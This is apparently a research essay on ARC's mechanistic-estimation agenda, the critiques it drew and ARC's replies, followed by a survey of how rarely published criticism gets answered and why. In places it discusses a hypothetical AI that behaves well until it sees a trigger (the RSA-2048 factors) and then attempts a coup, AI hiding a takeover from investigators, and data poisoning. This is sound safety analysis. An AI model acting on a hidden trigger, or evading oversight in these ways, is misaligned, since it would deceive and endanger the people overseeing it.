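Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) objected to the step of multiplying probabilities. Suppose a model does something terrible only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability that all three occur together is (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion. If they always occur together, it is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times as high. The true probability depends on how people write prompts, which no analysis of the model can determine.

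ARC's usual response was that its estimates only had to be as good as the model's own knowledge. If the model had learned that unkind prompts are often untrue, the explanation should include that too. Matolcsi thought this response was reasonable but incomplete. He said that after a year of trying, he still couldn't explain what it means for a model to "know" a probability in this sense.

Even a perfect estimate might be useless for training. Matolcsi borrowed an old example from Christiano, in which an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of the very large number RSA-2048 and then launches a coup. Someone who builds test inputs without knowing the factors has less than a 1 in 10³⁰⁰ chance of including them. A correct estimate of the probability of a coup would therefore be so small that training would have almost nothing to reduce, and the signal would be "lost in the noise".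 Matolcsi said ARC acknowledged the problem but had not proposed a solution.

The early experiments weren't encouraging either. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often small language models would produce particular rare outputs. ARC's approach did worse than importance sampling, which favours inputs likely to cause the rare output and then corrects for that bias. When a reader suggested that the paper counted in ARC's favour, Matolcsi answered that it was a negative result for ARC's methods, though not a conclusive one.

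### The replies of 2025

ARC listed the posts on its own blog. An ARC researcher thanked Matolcsi in the comments and said the posts described the plan, the common objections and ARC's usual responses well. The researcher was most worried by false alarms, empirical regularities and small estimates getting lost in the noise. But they thought the best reason for the research was a more limited goal, a formal theory of explanation that people could convincingly apply to neural networks, which would probably be useful for something.

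Matolcsi agreed that this would be exciting in itself, but thought it would also run into empirical regularities. The researcher discussed the point with others and then replied, "you are basically right". Any model worth worrying about learns from real data, so no realistic use of the theory could avoid the question. The researcher still thought explaining well-defined computations first would be easier, but now wanted ARC to do some work on both at once.

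Another commenter suggested replacing real inputs with the output of a second neural network, so that everything ARC had to explain would be mathematically defined. The answer was that this "just passes the buck", because someone has to train the second network on real data, and ARC would then have to explain that.

In response to the objection about the limited budget, a defender of the plan pointed out that ordinary training copes with the same difficulty. Training rewards better predictions, and the model somehow memorises "Obama" but works out a general rule about falling objects, without being told which to do. The defender suggested that a good scoring rule for explanations might work the same way, though neither side had one to test. The reply was that training favours whatever improves performance, whereas ARC's search would have to expose a model's scheming even when doing so neither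 simplified the explanation nor improved performance.

### A bolder plan

In 2026 someone who had just returned to ARC, evidently Christiano, answered the first post point by point in a comment. The commenter admitted that ARC hadn't had a clear view in 2025, when its researchers expected to treat some logical facts, such as "a queen is worth nine pawns", as inexplicable. The commenter called this "scary", because nothing would then stop them from treating "the model tells the truth" as inexplicable too.

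ARC now says it must explain everything about a purely computational system. A chess program plays by fixed rules, for example, so an explanation should predict how much less often the program wins after losing its queen, and do so more accurately than an estimate from playing many games. ARC accepts brute facts, meaning regularities it leaves unexplained, only where data comes from an unknown source, such as the internet. If it can't explain a purely computational system, it can no longer excuse the failure by calling the behaviour a brute fact.

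ARC also changed its estimators. In 2025 it imagined an estimator G(*X* | *π*), which takes a quantity *X* and an explanation *π* and returns one estimate. It now imagines a family of estimators, G_*m*(*X* | *π*), where *m* is the amount of compute. For a random network, *π* can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single explanation, roughly as large as the network, that covers everything the network has learned and helps with any typical question about it. The explanation can leave out the network's many unimportant details because the estimator can work them out as *m* grows. ARC therefore no longer has to decide in advance which behaviours deserve an explanation.

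The data is still the only reason "Obama" follows "Barack". ARC would learn such facts from the data and prefer the simplest set of facts from which it can deduce the network's behaviour. That set would not include "This model always behaves nicely", because stating this precisely takes about as much information as describing the whole model.

This answers the objection about dividing a limited budget, but only in theory, because ARC can't yet build the explanations. The comment also concedes that ARC must still choose which facts about the data to learn. The hope is that a system trained to predict the AI's training loss will also learn anything the AI learned in order to reduce that loss. Choosing the facts is a smaller problem than the one Matolcsi described, but of much the same kind. The comment says that empirical regularities aren't ARC's main focus now, and that the changes make the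 plan look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. It doesn't discuss the RSA-2048 example, which is in a different post.

Matolcsi, the critic, thanked the commenter for the update but said he was "no longer in the loop enough to constructively engage", and the exchange ended without his assessment of the detailed answer.

Readers of *Returning to ARC* pressed Christiano on what the explanations would be good for. He said nobody would ever read in one that "the model is trying to take over". Instead, people could use them to estimate how likely an investigation of some incident would be to find something horribly wrong, and that probability should jump when a takeover attempt begins. This fails if the AI hides its actions so well that no investigation would find them, which is the case ELK was about. Christiano has ideas for that case but called them "far from a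 complete story". Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* covers the original idea of raising an alarm when a model succeeds for the wrong reasons. Work on that idea is mostly on hold, and *A Mike's-Eye View* "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work.

### The odds, and what would count as failure

Christiano sees the plan as two bets. The first is that all computational behaviour has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than producing the behaviour, to which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. He also thinks there is a 20–30% chance that current alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he presents the work as a backup for that case. Taking all this into account, he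 estimates that a few years of ARC's work would lower the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

He also expects faster feedback than before. He thinks that if the plan is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months (February to August 2027).

ARC's main claim, the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of network and any desired precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as random sampling with the same compute. For a trained network, the estimator may also need an explanation of what the network learned in training. The principle is only that a good estimator exists, so failing to find one can't refute it. That failure can still count against ARC's plan, which depends on finding the estimators. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning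 a network's learned structure into better estimates, and that continued failure at simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

### Random networks

ARC has had most success with networks that nobody has trained. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, gave networks random weights and estimated their average output by the method of the small example above, passing cumulants from layer to layer. They proved that for a fixed number of layers, and if one wants enough precision, the best version needs less compute than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. At a width of 256, its advantage in experiments depended on depth:

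| Hidden layers | Best cumulant methods compared with sampling, for the same compute |
|---|---|
| 2 | Squared error about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Worse than sampling in the most detailed version |

The cumulant method did especially well on rare events, where the 2024 experiments had disappointed. With compute worth about 5,700 random runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero for anything rarer than 1 in 5,700. The cumulant method's typical error was under 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that. This answers part of Matolcsi's objection about small probabilities, but only for random networks and bell-curve inputs, and an event with a chance of 1 in 500,000 is still far more likely than guessing the factors of RSA-2048 at random.

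Trained networks remain the main difficulty. When the team used its estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the result was slightly worse than with ordinary training, perhaps because the method has good guarantees only for random weights. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compared ARC's goal to a proof by induction, which first establishes a starting case and then shows that each case leads to the next. In this comparison, random networks are part of the starting case, and following a network through training is the next step, which he expects to be much harder.

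Even very small trained networks are hard to explain. In January 2026 ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. ARC believed it more or less understood one with 32 parameters, but not one with 432. In August Christiano said explaining these models would be "a huge milestone".

### A contest that sampling led

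In June 2026, ARC invited the public to improve on its estimates for random networks (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

The contest's first phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd, the company running the contest, said in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that the gain from ARC's own third-order method shrank from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32, where the method was also unstable. A simpler version that tracks only means and variances had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. Small errors accumulate from one layer to the next.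 Deduction was more useful as an aid to sampling. One entry used an estimate of the activity in the sixth layer to correct random runs, which made them about 2.4 times as efficient.

These results don't refute ARC's expectation about the best possible algorithm, since they show only the best one found in a few weeks. The leading contestants published nothing, so their exact methods aren't publicly known. But ARC had hoped that outsiders would extend its methods to deeper networks, and in the first phase they mostly found that other methods worked better. For the second phase, which closed on 17 October with $100,000 in prizes, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to make cumulant methods more competitive. A win for those methods in the second phase would therefore provide little evidence about how well they work on deep networks.

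### A conjecture refuted by an AI

ARC had also hoped to prove something stronger than the matching sampling principle. The squared error of random sampling is proportional to 1/*m* after *m* samples, so the sum of the errors over every *m* is infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite sum, which would mean beating sampling by a factor that grows roughly like a logarithm. Having a finite sum is a purely formal property, so if the conjecture were true, ARC could have had AI systems search for such estimators without defining "mechanistic".

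On 4 December 2026, *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie et al., 2026) reported a counterexample that makes the conjecture very likely false. The counterexample disproves a version of the conjecture about how many pieces of information an estimator must look up. An internal OpenAI model produced it shortly before publication, and the team verified it in Lean. The team had already found estimators with a finite total squared error for several problems, including estimating the fraction of solutions to random logic puzzles. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, and the team considers it only a small reason to doubt that principle. A finite total was an imperfect proxy for being mechanistic, because some methods that spread their samples evenly also achieve it.

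The conjecture had taken about a person-year of work. Hilton and colleagues call that "a strategic mistake, even ex ante", mainly because they should have foreseen that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, to make better use of AI systems as they improve.

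## How often published criticism is answered, in alignment and in other sciences

David Matolcsi received a point-by-point answer to his objections to ARC's plan after more than a year. Well-known disputes like his can't show how often criticism is answered. Estimating that rate requires a sample of criticisms chosen without regard to fame, and researchers have collected such samples in other sciences. One team counted authors' replies. Most of the others counted citations, which show whether other scientists changed how they used the criticised work.

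### Replies in journals

*Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* (Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues, 2022) examined the 15 journals with the highest impact factors in each of 22 disciplines, 330 in all. Only 207 (63%) accepted criticism of papers they had published, and many of those set tight limits. For example, the *New England Journal of Medicine* limited letters to 175 words and required them within three weeks of the original paper's publication.

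The team then randomly picked ten articles from 2018 from each of the 207 journals (one had published only six) and in 2021 checked each article's web page for links to critiques. Of the 2,066 articles, 39 (1.9%) had at least one, with 58 critiques in total.

| What followed | Number of critiques, out of 58 |
|---|---|
| The authors replied | 44 |
| The authors replied that their main conclusions still stood | 41 |
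| The authors' reply included a new analysis | 4 |
| The authors' reply included new data | 2 |
| The journal published a correction | 2 |

About three-quarters of the critiques got a reply, and nearly all the replies conceded nothing important. Hardwicke and colleagues, who didn't try to judge who was right, wrote that the authors seemed "almost entirely immune to the criticisms raised". Some critiques gave the authors little to concede. A typical critique was about 250 words long, and 51 of the 58 contained no new data or analysis.

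The 76% reply rate also has limited generality. Of the critiques, 35 came from clinical medicine and 18 came from a single journal. Authors replied more often to letters and commentaries than to comments on a journal's website, which are the sample's closest equivalent to LessWrong comments.

The study provides little evidence about computer science. Seven of the 15 computer science journals it covered accepted critiques, and the team found no critiques of the 70 articles it sampled from them. But at the overall rate of 1.9%, a sample of 70 would contain no criticised articles about a quarter of the time. The study also didn't cover conferences, where machine learning researchers mainly publish.

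### What criticism does to citations

Even a strong rebuttal has little effect if the people who use the original paper never hear about it. In 2011 Jeannette Banobi, Trevor Branch and Ray Hilborn tested this in fisheries science, using seven papers that other researchers had rebutted. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is something fishy going on* (2011) pointed out that the sample was small but that all seven papers had appeared in *Nature* or *Science*. According to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011), researchers had cited the seven papers 2,982 times and the 24 rebuttals 323 times. Rebuttals have less time to collect citations because they come out later, but even per year the originals averaged 17 times more citations.

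Banobi and colleagues also scored how far each citing paper accepted the original. The few authors who cited a rebuttal typically moved only from full support (5) to neutrality (3), and 8% of the papers that cited a rebuttal suggested that the rebuttal supported the original.

Hilborn took part in these disputes himself, having written three of the ten rebuttals to a 2006 *Science* paper that projected the collapse of all marine fisheries by 2048. Branch (2013), in *Citation patterns of a controversial and high-impact paper*, examined 664 papers that cited the 2006 paper and found that only 11% mentioned the projection. The rest cited it for something else, so a rebuttal of the projection gave them little reason to stop. Raw citation counts can therefore overstate how often scientists disregard rebuttals.

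Psychology has provided larger samples, because several big projects have repeated published experiments. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examined 80 papers from three such projects, which covered psychology, economics and experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate gained about 16 more citations a year than papers that replicated, and the gap hardly changed after the failures became public. Of roughly 2,000 later citations checked, only 12% acknowledged the failure.

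The first of these results is disputed. *Revised* (2019), a post on Ruben Arslan's website, had already compared 99 studies from the psychology project and found a citation difference of less than 1%. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used only the 41 psychology papers for which experts had bet on the outcome, and their gap was largest for *Nature* and *Science*. Still, the margin of error in the 99-study comparison runs from about a third fewer citations to about 50% more, so a substantial gap could exist in psychology too.

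Whether unreliable papers attract more citations is in any case a different question from whether criticism reduces them. Paul von Hippel addressed the second question in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (2022), using 98 articles that came out in 2008 and whose replications came out in 2015. Compared with a successful replication, a failed one lowered later citations by 5% to 9%, which was too little to distinguish from no effect. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication. (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's 12% is a looser measure, since they counted any mention that a result had failed to replicate.)

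*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) used a larger sample, 228 papers that had failed to replicate, and did find a decline, which averaged 14% over 14 years and grew with time. This doesn't really contradict von Hippel, whose smaller sample could easily have missed an effect of that size. The two studies also made different comparisons, and the later one tested for a change in each paper's own citation trend. If 14% is right, a paper that would have gained 40 citations a year gains about 34.

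Stronger evidence against a finding doesn't seem to change how it is cited very much. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, another project led by Hardwicke, tracked citations of four well-known psychology findings after teams from many laboratories had contradicted them. Pesquisa FAPESP's *The slow path to self-correction in science* reports that researchers kept citing the four papers at a similar rate. Favourable citations fell slightly and critical ones rose slightly, but most authors didn't mention the new results.

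### Counting critiques in alignment

Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of alignment. The nearest thing is the annual "Shallow review of technical AI safety" from Arb Research, which has an entry for each research programme, often with a list of critiques. Excluding entries for whole companies, the 2025 edition covers 74 programmes and lists at least one critique for 53 of them.

| Area | Programmes | With at least one listed critique |
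|---|---|---|
| Controlling current models from the outside | 25 | 21 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 9 |
| Safety by construction | 3 | 3 |
| Using AI to solve alignment | 5 | 3 |
| Theory | 9 | 5 |
| Systems of many AIs and people | 6 | 0 |
| Evaluations | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 74 | 53 |

One of the 53 should be removed from the list, because the only critique cited for it doesn't exist. The entry on "neglected approaches", the work of a company called AE Studio, cites "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage". A reader from the company pointed out that the link was a made-up placeholder and that the titles listed for the company's own work were also invented. The reader suspected that a language model was responsible. Arb had used language models for limited tasks, including formatting, but said that people had written the review.

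Of the remaining 52, six draw on a single pool of general critiques of training and prompting methods. At least eight list a critique that also appears among the programme's own results. For example, the review lists the finding that a small number of samples can poison a model of any size both as an output of research on defending against data poisoning and as a critique of that research. It makes little sense to ask whether researchers replied to a criticism they wrote themselves.

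The critiques also differ widely in substance. For Scientist AI, a proposal to build systems that explain the world without acting in it, the review calls critiques "hard to find" and points readers to a comment. A reader of the 2024 edition complained that Adam Gleave's critique of guaranteed-safe AI expressed doubt without giving reasons. A note in that edition reports one person's view that the critique lacks concrete criticism, but the 2025 edition still lists Gleave. One of the critiques listed under reverse engineering is Christopher Potts's essay on sceptical views of interpretability, which largely defends the field.

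The list omits some important objections. Its entry for debate includes a 2022 post, *The limits of AI safety via debate*, but not the 2020 report on obfuscated arguments, which researchers have spent years trying to answer. The list has no critique of agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents and goals are, although people have been arguing about MIRI's work in this area for more than a decade.

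Arb spent about two hours on each entry and describes its coverage of critiques as "likely severely lacking" on the *Methodology* page of the review's website. The team looked for critiques by following links from LessWrong posts, checking who had cited a paper on Google Scholar, and searching by hand. It generally left out criticism on social networks. An empty critiques line therefore means only that a quick search found nothing. The six programmes about systems of many AIs and people may have no listed critiques because few people work on them. Arb estimates 5 to 15 full-time equivalents for each.

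The review suggests that most alignment programmes have attracted some published criticism. It has no place to record replies, so it can't show how much of that criticism was answered, and no other count of replies in alignment appears to exist. It also can't show how many programmes ended because of an objection, since its "graveyard" of inactive work has three entries and gives no reason for any of them.

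### What a count of replies would have to settle

Someone could search for replies to critiques of the 52 programmes with real critiques, but would first have to decide how long to allow for a reply. A search in the summer of 2025 would have found short replies to Matolcsi but missed the detailed answer published in 2026. Hardwicke and colleagues searched about three years after the original papers appeared, which was long enough for most exchanges in a medical journal. Alignment disputes can take longer. The first new debate protocol to address obfuscated arguments came out three years after the report on them.

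Replies can also be harder to find in alignment. Journals generally link a letter to the authors' response, so readers can find both quickly. In alignment, the best answer to a forum post may be a theorem in someone else's paper, and a researcher who searched only the comments would record the post as unanswered.

The reply rate also depends on what counts as a reply. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered one part of Quintin Pope's long critique, but not the part on which Pope most wanted a response. One person could count this as a reply and another could count it as no reply. Hardwicke's team counted every reply, whatever it contained, and a fair comparison would have to do the same.

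Even if both rates were counted by the same rules, they would cover different kinds of criticism. Editors had accepted all 58 of the journal critiques, and nobody knows how many others they rejected. Anyone can post an objection on LessWrong, including a confused one that a journal would reject. So even if alignment researchers answered only 40% of objections, they might still be answering a larger share of the good ones than medical researchers do.

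Alignment could also have a higher reply rate than other sciences. It is a small field whose members read the same two websites, so an author is likely to see a serious critique and may well know the person who wrote it. Replies need no editor's permission and have no word limit. A high reply rate might therefore show only that replying is easy, not that the replies are any better than the 41 journal replies in which authors said nothing had changed.

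It would be more useful to record whether authors responded to a criticism by correcting the paper, changing the method, withdrawing a claim or defending it with new evidence. Journal authors in Hardwicke's sample did little of this. Alignment researchers seem to have done more in several well-known disputes. For example, Geoffrey Irving publicly agreed with Beth Barnes's reservations about his new debate protocol, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its own negative results. But these are among the disputes that people remember, so we can't conclude from them that alignment researchers concede more readily than other scientists.

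A second count, modeled on the citation studies, would be easier. Among the papers that have cited the disputed RLHF experiment since Aaryan Chandna and colleagues published their critique of it, one could count how many mention the critique. In psychology, the comparable figures were 12% and less than 3%.

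## What rewards raising an objection over resolving it

One likely reason some objections go unanswered is that researchers often gain more by raising an objection or starting something new than by settling an old dispute.

### A small model of hours and credit

A critic only has to find one flaw in a proposal, and fixing it without creating another can take far longer. For example, Barnes and Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments in a single report in 2020, and theorists were still working on it six years later.

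The illustrative table below uses Oliver Habryka's guess that a reply takes five times as long to write as the criticism. The other numbers are made up. A point of credit stands for whatever researchers value, such as citations, job offers or the respect of colleagues.

| What a researcher does | Hours | Expected credit | Credit per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic writes an objection | 20 | 4 | 20 |
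| Defender writes a full answer | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Independent replicator repeats the disputed experiment | 400 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Any of them starts a new project | 400 | 40 | 10 |

The critic earns credit four times as fast as the defender. The comparison between defending and new research matters more, because the defender would otherwise be doing new research. With 100 spare hours, a defender gains 5 points by answering the objection or 10 by working on a new project. A replicator who repeats the experiment gives up 30 points.

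The critic's 4 points are the least certain number. If most objections go unnoticed and the average one earns only 1 point, critics earn no more points per hour than defenders. If the original researchers share working code and this cuts the replicator's 400 hours to 100, replication earns as many points per hour as new research, even if each replication earns no more points than before.

### New claims earn the most

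Careful critics seem to get little credit too. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model). The critique has 2% as many citations as the paper. Another critic, Kirsch, chose the journal TMLR because it explicitly invites reproducibility studies, but still had to push back hard against uninterested reviewers.

Researchers have cited Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as lists of numbers, nearly 14,000 times. One of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible, but readers can learn this only by piecing together comments from around the internet.

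There are exceptions. Agarwal and colleagues won an award in 2021 for re-examining more than 16 prominent reinforcement learning papers and concluding that many of the claimed improvements weren't real. Some of the papers were six years old by then, and other researchers had been building on them since they came out.

The rewards favour new claims and quick objections over thorough refutations. A defence may be even harder to publish than a refutation, since at best it shows that people can keep their existing beliefs.

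### Why a defender may keep quiet

A reply can also make things worse for the defender. Suppose a persuasive reply gains 10 points, but an unpersuasive one loses 5 because it draws attention to the weakness. A defender who is two-thirds sure of persuading readers can expect to gain 5 points, the figure in the table. One who is less than one-third sure does better to say nothing. Even a defender certain to succeed gains only 10 points for 100 hours, no more than from new research. So an author's silence is poor evidence that they have no answer.

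A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who started there in 2018, described a similar calculation in a comment on Richard Ngo's *What just happened?*. The commenter recalls that the staff wanted either positive attention or none. They coached researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as alarmism from science fiction, and to say that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design. It took months of internal campaigning before the safety team could publish more. The resistance came from the middle of the organisation, not the top, and eased as concern about AI became more respectable. In this account, which is only one person's recollection, DeepMind avoided a whole class of objections because answering them would have attracted controversy.

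Authors can also avoid making any claim definite enough to attack. Schaeffer and colleagues quote Nicholas Carlini's complaint about InstaHide, a method for protecting private data that won second place in a Bell Labs competition even though its inventors never defined what they meant by "private". Without a definition, nobody could write a paper proving their privacy claim wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tried to encourage the opposite behaviour. When OpenAI published its plan for alignment research, they disagreed with the plan but strongly praised the company for stating one. Their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up their message, which challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. Publishing a plan gives critics much more to criticise, so it is sensible for them to praise companies that do it.

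### Critics who work for the company

Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that he couldn't find any public criticism of OpenAI from the years when Paul Christiano worked there, although he understands that Christiano opposed some of its plans internally. Ngo thinks this silence did harm, because outsiders took Christiano's good reputation as evidence for the company's strategy. He says he did no better himself at OpenAI. A commenter who had been on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team remembered telling everyone involved in WebGPT that letting models look things up was a bad plan for making them honest. Outsiders couldn't have known about that objection or whether anyone answered it.

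Employees can speak more freely once they leave, though not always immediately. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to promise not to disparage it, but stopped in 2024 after a public outcry. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and that several researchers had left other AI companies in the same way.

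Resigning can also bring a large audience, but it takes planning. According to a comment on *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities*, Coxon had to find an interested journalist and then time his departure to the *Wall Street Journal* article. A former employee also loses access to the company's models, and so is less able to help fix whatever is wrong with them.

Some current employees do speak out. Fortune reported that two, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly confirmed some of what Coxon had said. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a letter from 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asking for the ability to control the pace of development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. But joining a thousand colleagues in a general appeal is much safer than publishing an objection to a method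 your own team uses. As Ngo wrote in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, speaking freely is also riskier for researchers who are younger and have less money.

### Problems that customers notice

Companies have a commercial reason to answer some objections. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems that may be more capable than people, commented under *What just happened?* that many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. Fixing them makes the products better, so he thinks alignment research will inevitably help companies sell AI. Another commenter borrowed a distinction from Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, between problems that are easy to recognise and those that are not. The commenter argued that companies will work on the first kind anyway, so safety researchers should worry more about the second.

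Companies have a stronger commercial reason to fix the flaws in RLHF that users notice. When people noticed GPT-4o's flattery, OpenAI acted within days. RLHF also relies on human judgments of answers to hard questions, even when people can't tell whether those answers are right. Users who can't tell won't complain that an answer is wrong, so this flaw does little to hurt a chatbot's sales.

Companies may also have answers they don't publish. Marks said he publishes less than he used to. Some of his team's work applies obvious techniques to Anthropic's own training system, and some would reveal confidential details. Some makes models more valuable, so he would have to argue with colleagues about releasing it. A critic outside Anthropic can't tell whether the company has dealt with an objection privately or ignored it.

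### When researchers move on

Ngo writes that Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike justified RLHF as a first step towards better ways of supervising AI, but that, to a first approximation, "this next thing never came". He knows of only two attempts at more principled research of this kind at OpenAI, and neither went very far. This criticism is too harsh on debate, which Irving and others have developed for years outside OpenAI, and which Ngo acknowledges in a footnote has produced substantial theoretical results. The criticism fits amplification better. Yudkowsky's objections to amplification lost most of their urgency when its main advocate turned to other problems, and nobody gains much now by settling them.

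Critics move on too, as David Matolcsi had by the time ARC's detailed answer appeared.

Junior researchers may be especially likely to join a topic late and leave it early. One commenter on *What just happened?* thought many of them had copied Redwood Research's work on AI control, which aims to stop an untrustworthy AI from doing damage, without understanding why Redwood had chosen it. The commenter thought many had largely wasted their time, and worried the same would happen with Redwood's newer projects. People who don't know why a method seemed promising will struggle to judge whether an objection defeats it.

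### The case for cheap criticism

It is useful that objections take less time to write than answers. In the model above, 20 objections take 400 hours to write. If one of them stops a 400-hour project that was bound to fail, the critics have saved as much time as they spent, even if the other 19 were worthless. ARC relied on this in its work on eliciting latent knowledge, where a "breaker" looked for flaws in each proposal from a "builder".

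The calculation changes if somebody has to answer every objection in full, because twenty answers take 2,000 hours, five times as long as the doomed project. A field that wants plenty of criticism therefore has to leave some of it unanswered, and readers have to decide which objections matter. Schaeffer and colleagues propose that reviewers reject critiques that quibble over details or only dispute who deserves credit for an idea.

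Some critiques are also wrong. Zhang and colleagues reported that the defence against adversarial examples in "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" was not robust, but later found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. If the inventors of the defence had rushed to repair it after the first report, they might have been fixing a problem that was partly the critics' mistake.

Critics don't have to fix what they criticise. Raising an objection takes different skills from resolving it, and Barnes's objection was useful without her inventing a new debate protocol. Because she and Christiano had described it precisely, Brown-Cohen and Irving knew what their protocol had to overcome. This division of labour works when somebody does try to resolve the objection, but the model suggests that researchers will be slow to do so.

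### Does the field learn from its mistakes?

Ngo makes the broader charge that the alignment community has been very bad at learning from the past decade and at holding anyone responsible for it. In *What just happened?* he blames a fear of criticising powerful people and a habit of assuming everyone means well. He wants researchers to state publicly which beliefs their big decisions depend on, and to say so when those beliefs turn out to be false or their reasons change. He thinks individuals should do this in their own names, because nobody feels responsible for a group statement.

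Marks gave the fullest answer. He agreed that he would have made most of the choices Ngo criticised, and that he should change what he does if they had made things worse. But he thought Ngo had considered only the harms. Today's models could do a lot more damage than they do, he argued, and they write out much of their reasoning in language people can monitor. He suspected that alignment research was partly responsible for both. He also thought Ngo had good science backwards, because it takes practical tests to tell real insights from illusions.

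Ngo replied that nobody can reliably tell what would have happened otherwise, so he looks at how people reasoned. He imagined campaigners who foresee the First World War and work on weapons targeting to spare civilians. Their success attracts huge investment in weapons, and soon nobody can tell the sincere members of the movement from those making excuses. Marks found part of this persuasive, especially the idea that companies can use safety researchers' reputations to recruit people for other work, but he declined to publicly disown the field. He said he avoids denouncing or promoting groups because he wants readers to take what he writes at face value.

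Ngo proposed treating arguments about hard-to-check alternatives as rationalisations unless the person making them has shown unusual integrity. Another commenter objected to this rule, expecting it to exclude too many good plans. That seems right, because almost any decision about research, including a decision to stop, depends on a guess about what would happen without that research.

Wei Dai explained the field's mistakes differently. He thought people are simply bad at strategy, and pointed out that MIRI, which Ngo admires, had once planned to build a self-improving AI itself with a small team. Although Ngo wants more public accountability, he was frustrated that readers had voted this comment to the top of the thread, since it hardly engaged with his post and left him to work out its implications.

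Ngo did change his mind in places. When a commenter showed that Yudkowsky had praised one of OpenAI's early papers on learning from human feedback, he said this moved him a little towards thinking the work had been a reasonable bet at the time. Another reader then explained that Yudkowsky had mainly liked the paper's measurement of what happens when optimisation goes too far.

Ngo's charge fits the field's strategic decisions better than its research. Researchers have publicly corrected technical claims about debate, interpretability and ARC's conjecture, sometimes within months. They have published far fewer reassessments of their decisions to join a particular company or help build a particular product. Such decisions are harder to test, and admitting a mistake may mean giving up a job.

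### Attempts to change the rewards

Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where critics could earn the same prestige as other authors. Reviewers would check that the criticised authors had a chance to respond, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper. NeurIPS set a precedent in 2021 when it gave datasets and benchmarks their own track because researchers had too little incentive to publish them. In 2020, workshops at two conferences also invited authors to correct their own earlier papers.

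The new NeurIPS track for reproducibility papers covers part of what Schaeffer and colleagues proposed, but not refutations by argument alone. Their proposed track would give the most recognition to papers that overturn important and widely held beliefs. A successful defence leaves beliefs as they were, so the track would help a replicator who finds a mistake more than one who confirms the original result.

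ICLR's blog post track, which began in 2022, accepts peer-reviewed posts about published research. Researchers can now earn a publication from a bug report without presenting it as a new discovery, as Chandna and colleagues did. Anyone who finds their report also finds the reply. But the track doesn't pay for the computer time or human evaluators that their dispute still needs.

LessWrong's annual review asks users to nominate posts from an earlier year, reassess them and vote on the best. The delay gives evidence time to accumulate, and authors can review their own work, as Segerie did when he graded his claims about interpretability. A self-review takes a few hours and can earn the author some respect for honesty. However, authors' participation is voluntary, and forgotten posts are unlikely to be nominated.

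Prizes pay people directly for answers. ARC's ELK prize produced no full solution and left ARC with 197 proposals to judge. A prize works best when checking an entry takes much less time than producing it, which is often not true of arguments about future AI.

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out who is right. The MIRI Conversations of late 2021 may be the closest that alignment's best-known theorists have come to one. The last of these written discussions was between Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah, with comments from Soares and others. In *No77e's Shortform*, No77e complained that the participants hadn't systematically used "double crux", a technique in which both sides look for a single claim that would change each of their minds. No77e thought the discussions could have ended with a short, precise account of the disagreement. The following summer, Christiano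 still had a long list of disagreements with Yudkowsky.

Collaboration has worked better on narrower questions. Atticus Geiger became a co-author of the paper that criticised his method, and the three computer scientists who corrected the theorem about prover-estimator debate became co-authors too, so people on different sides of each criticism could share credit for the result. Both groups also had a network or a theorem to examine together, which the participants in the MIRI Conversations mostly lacked.

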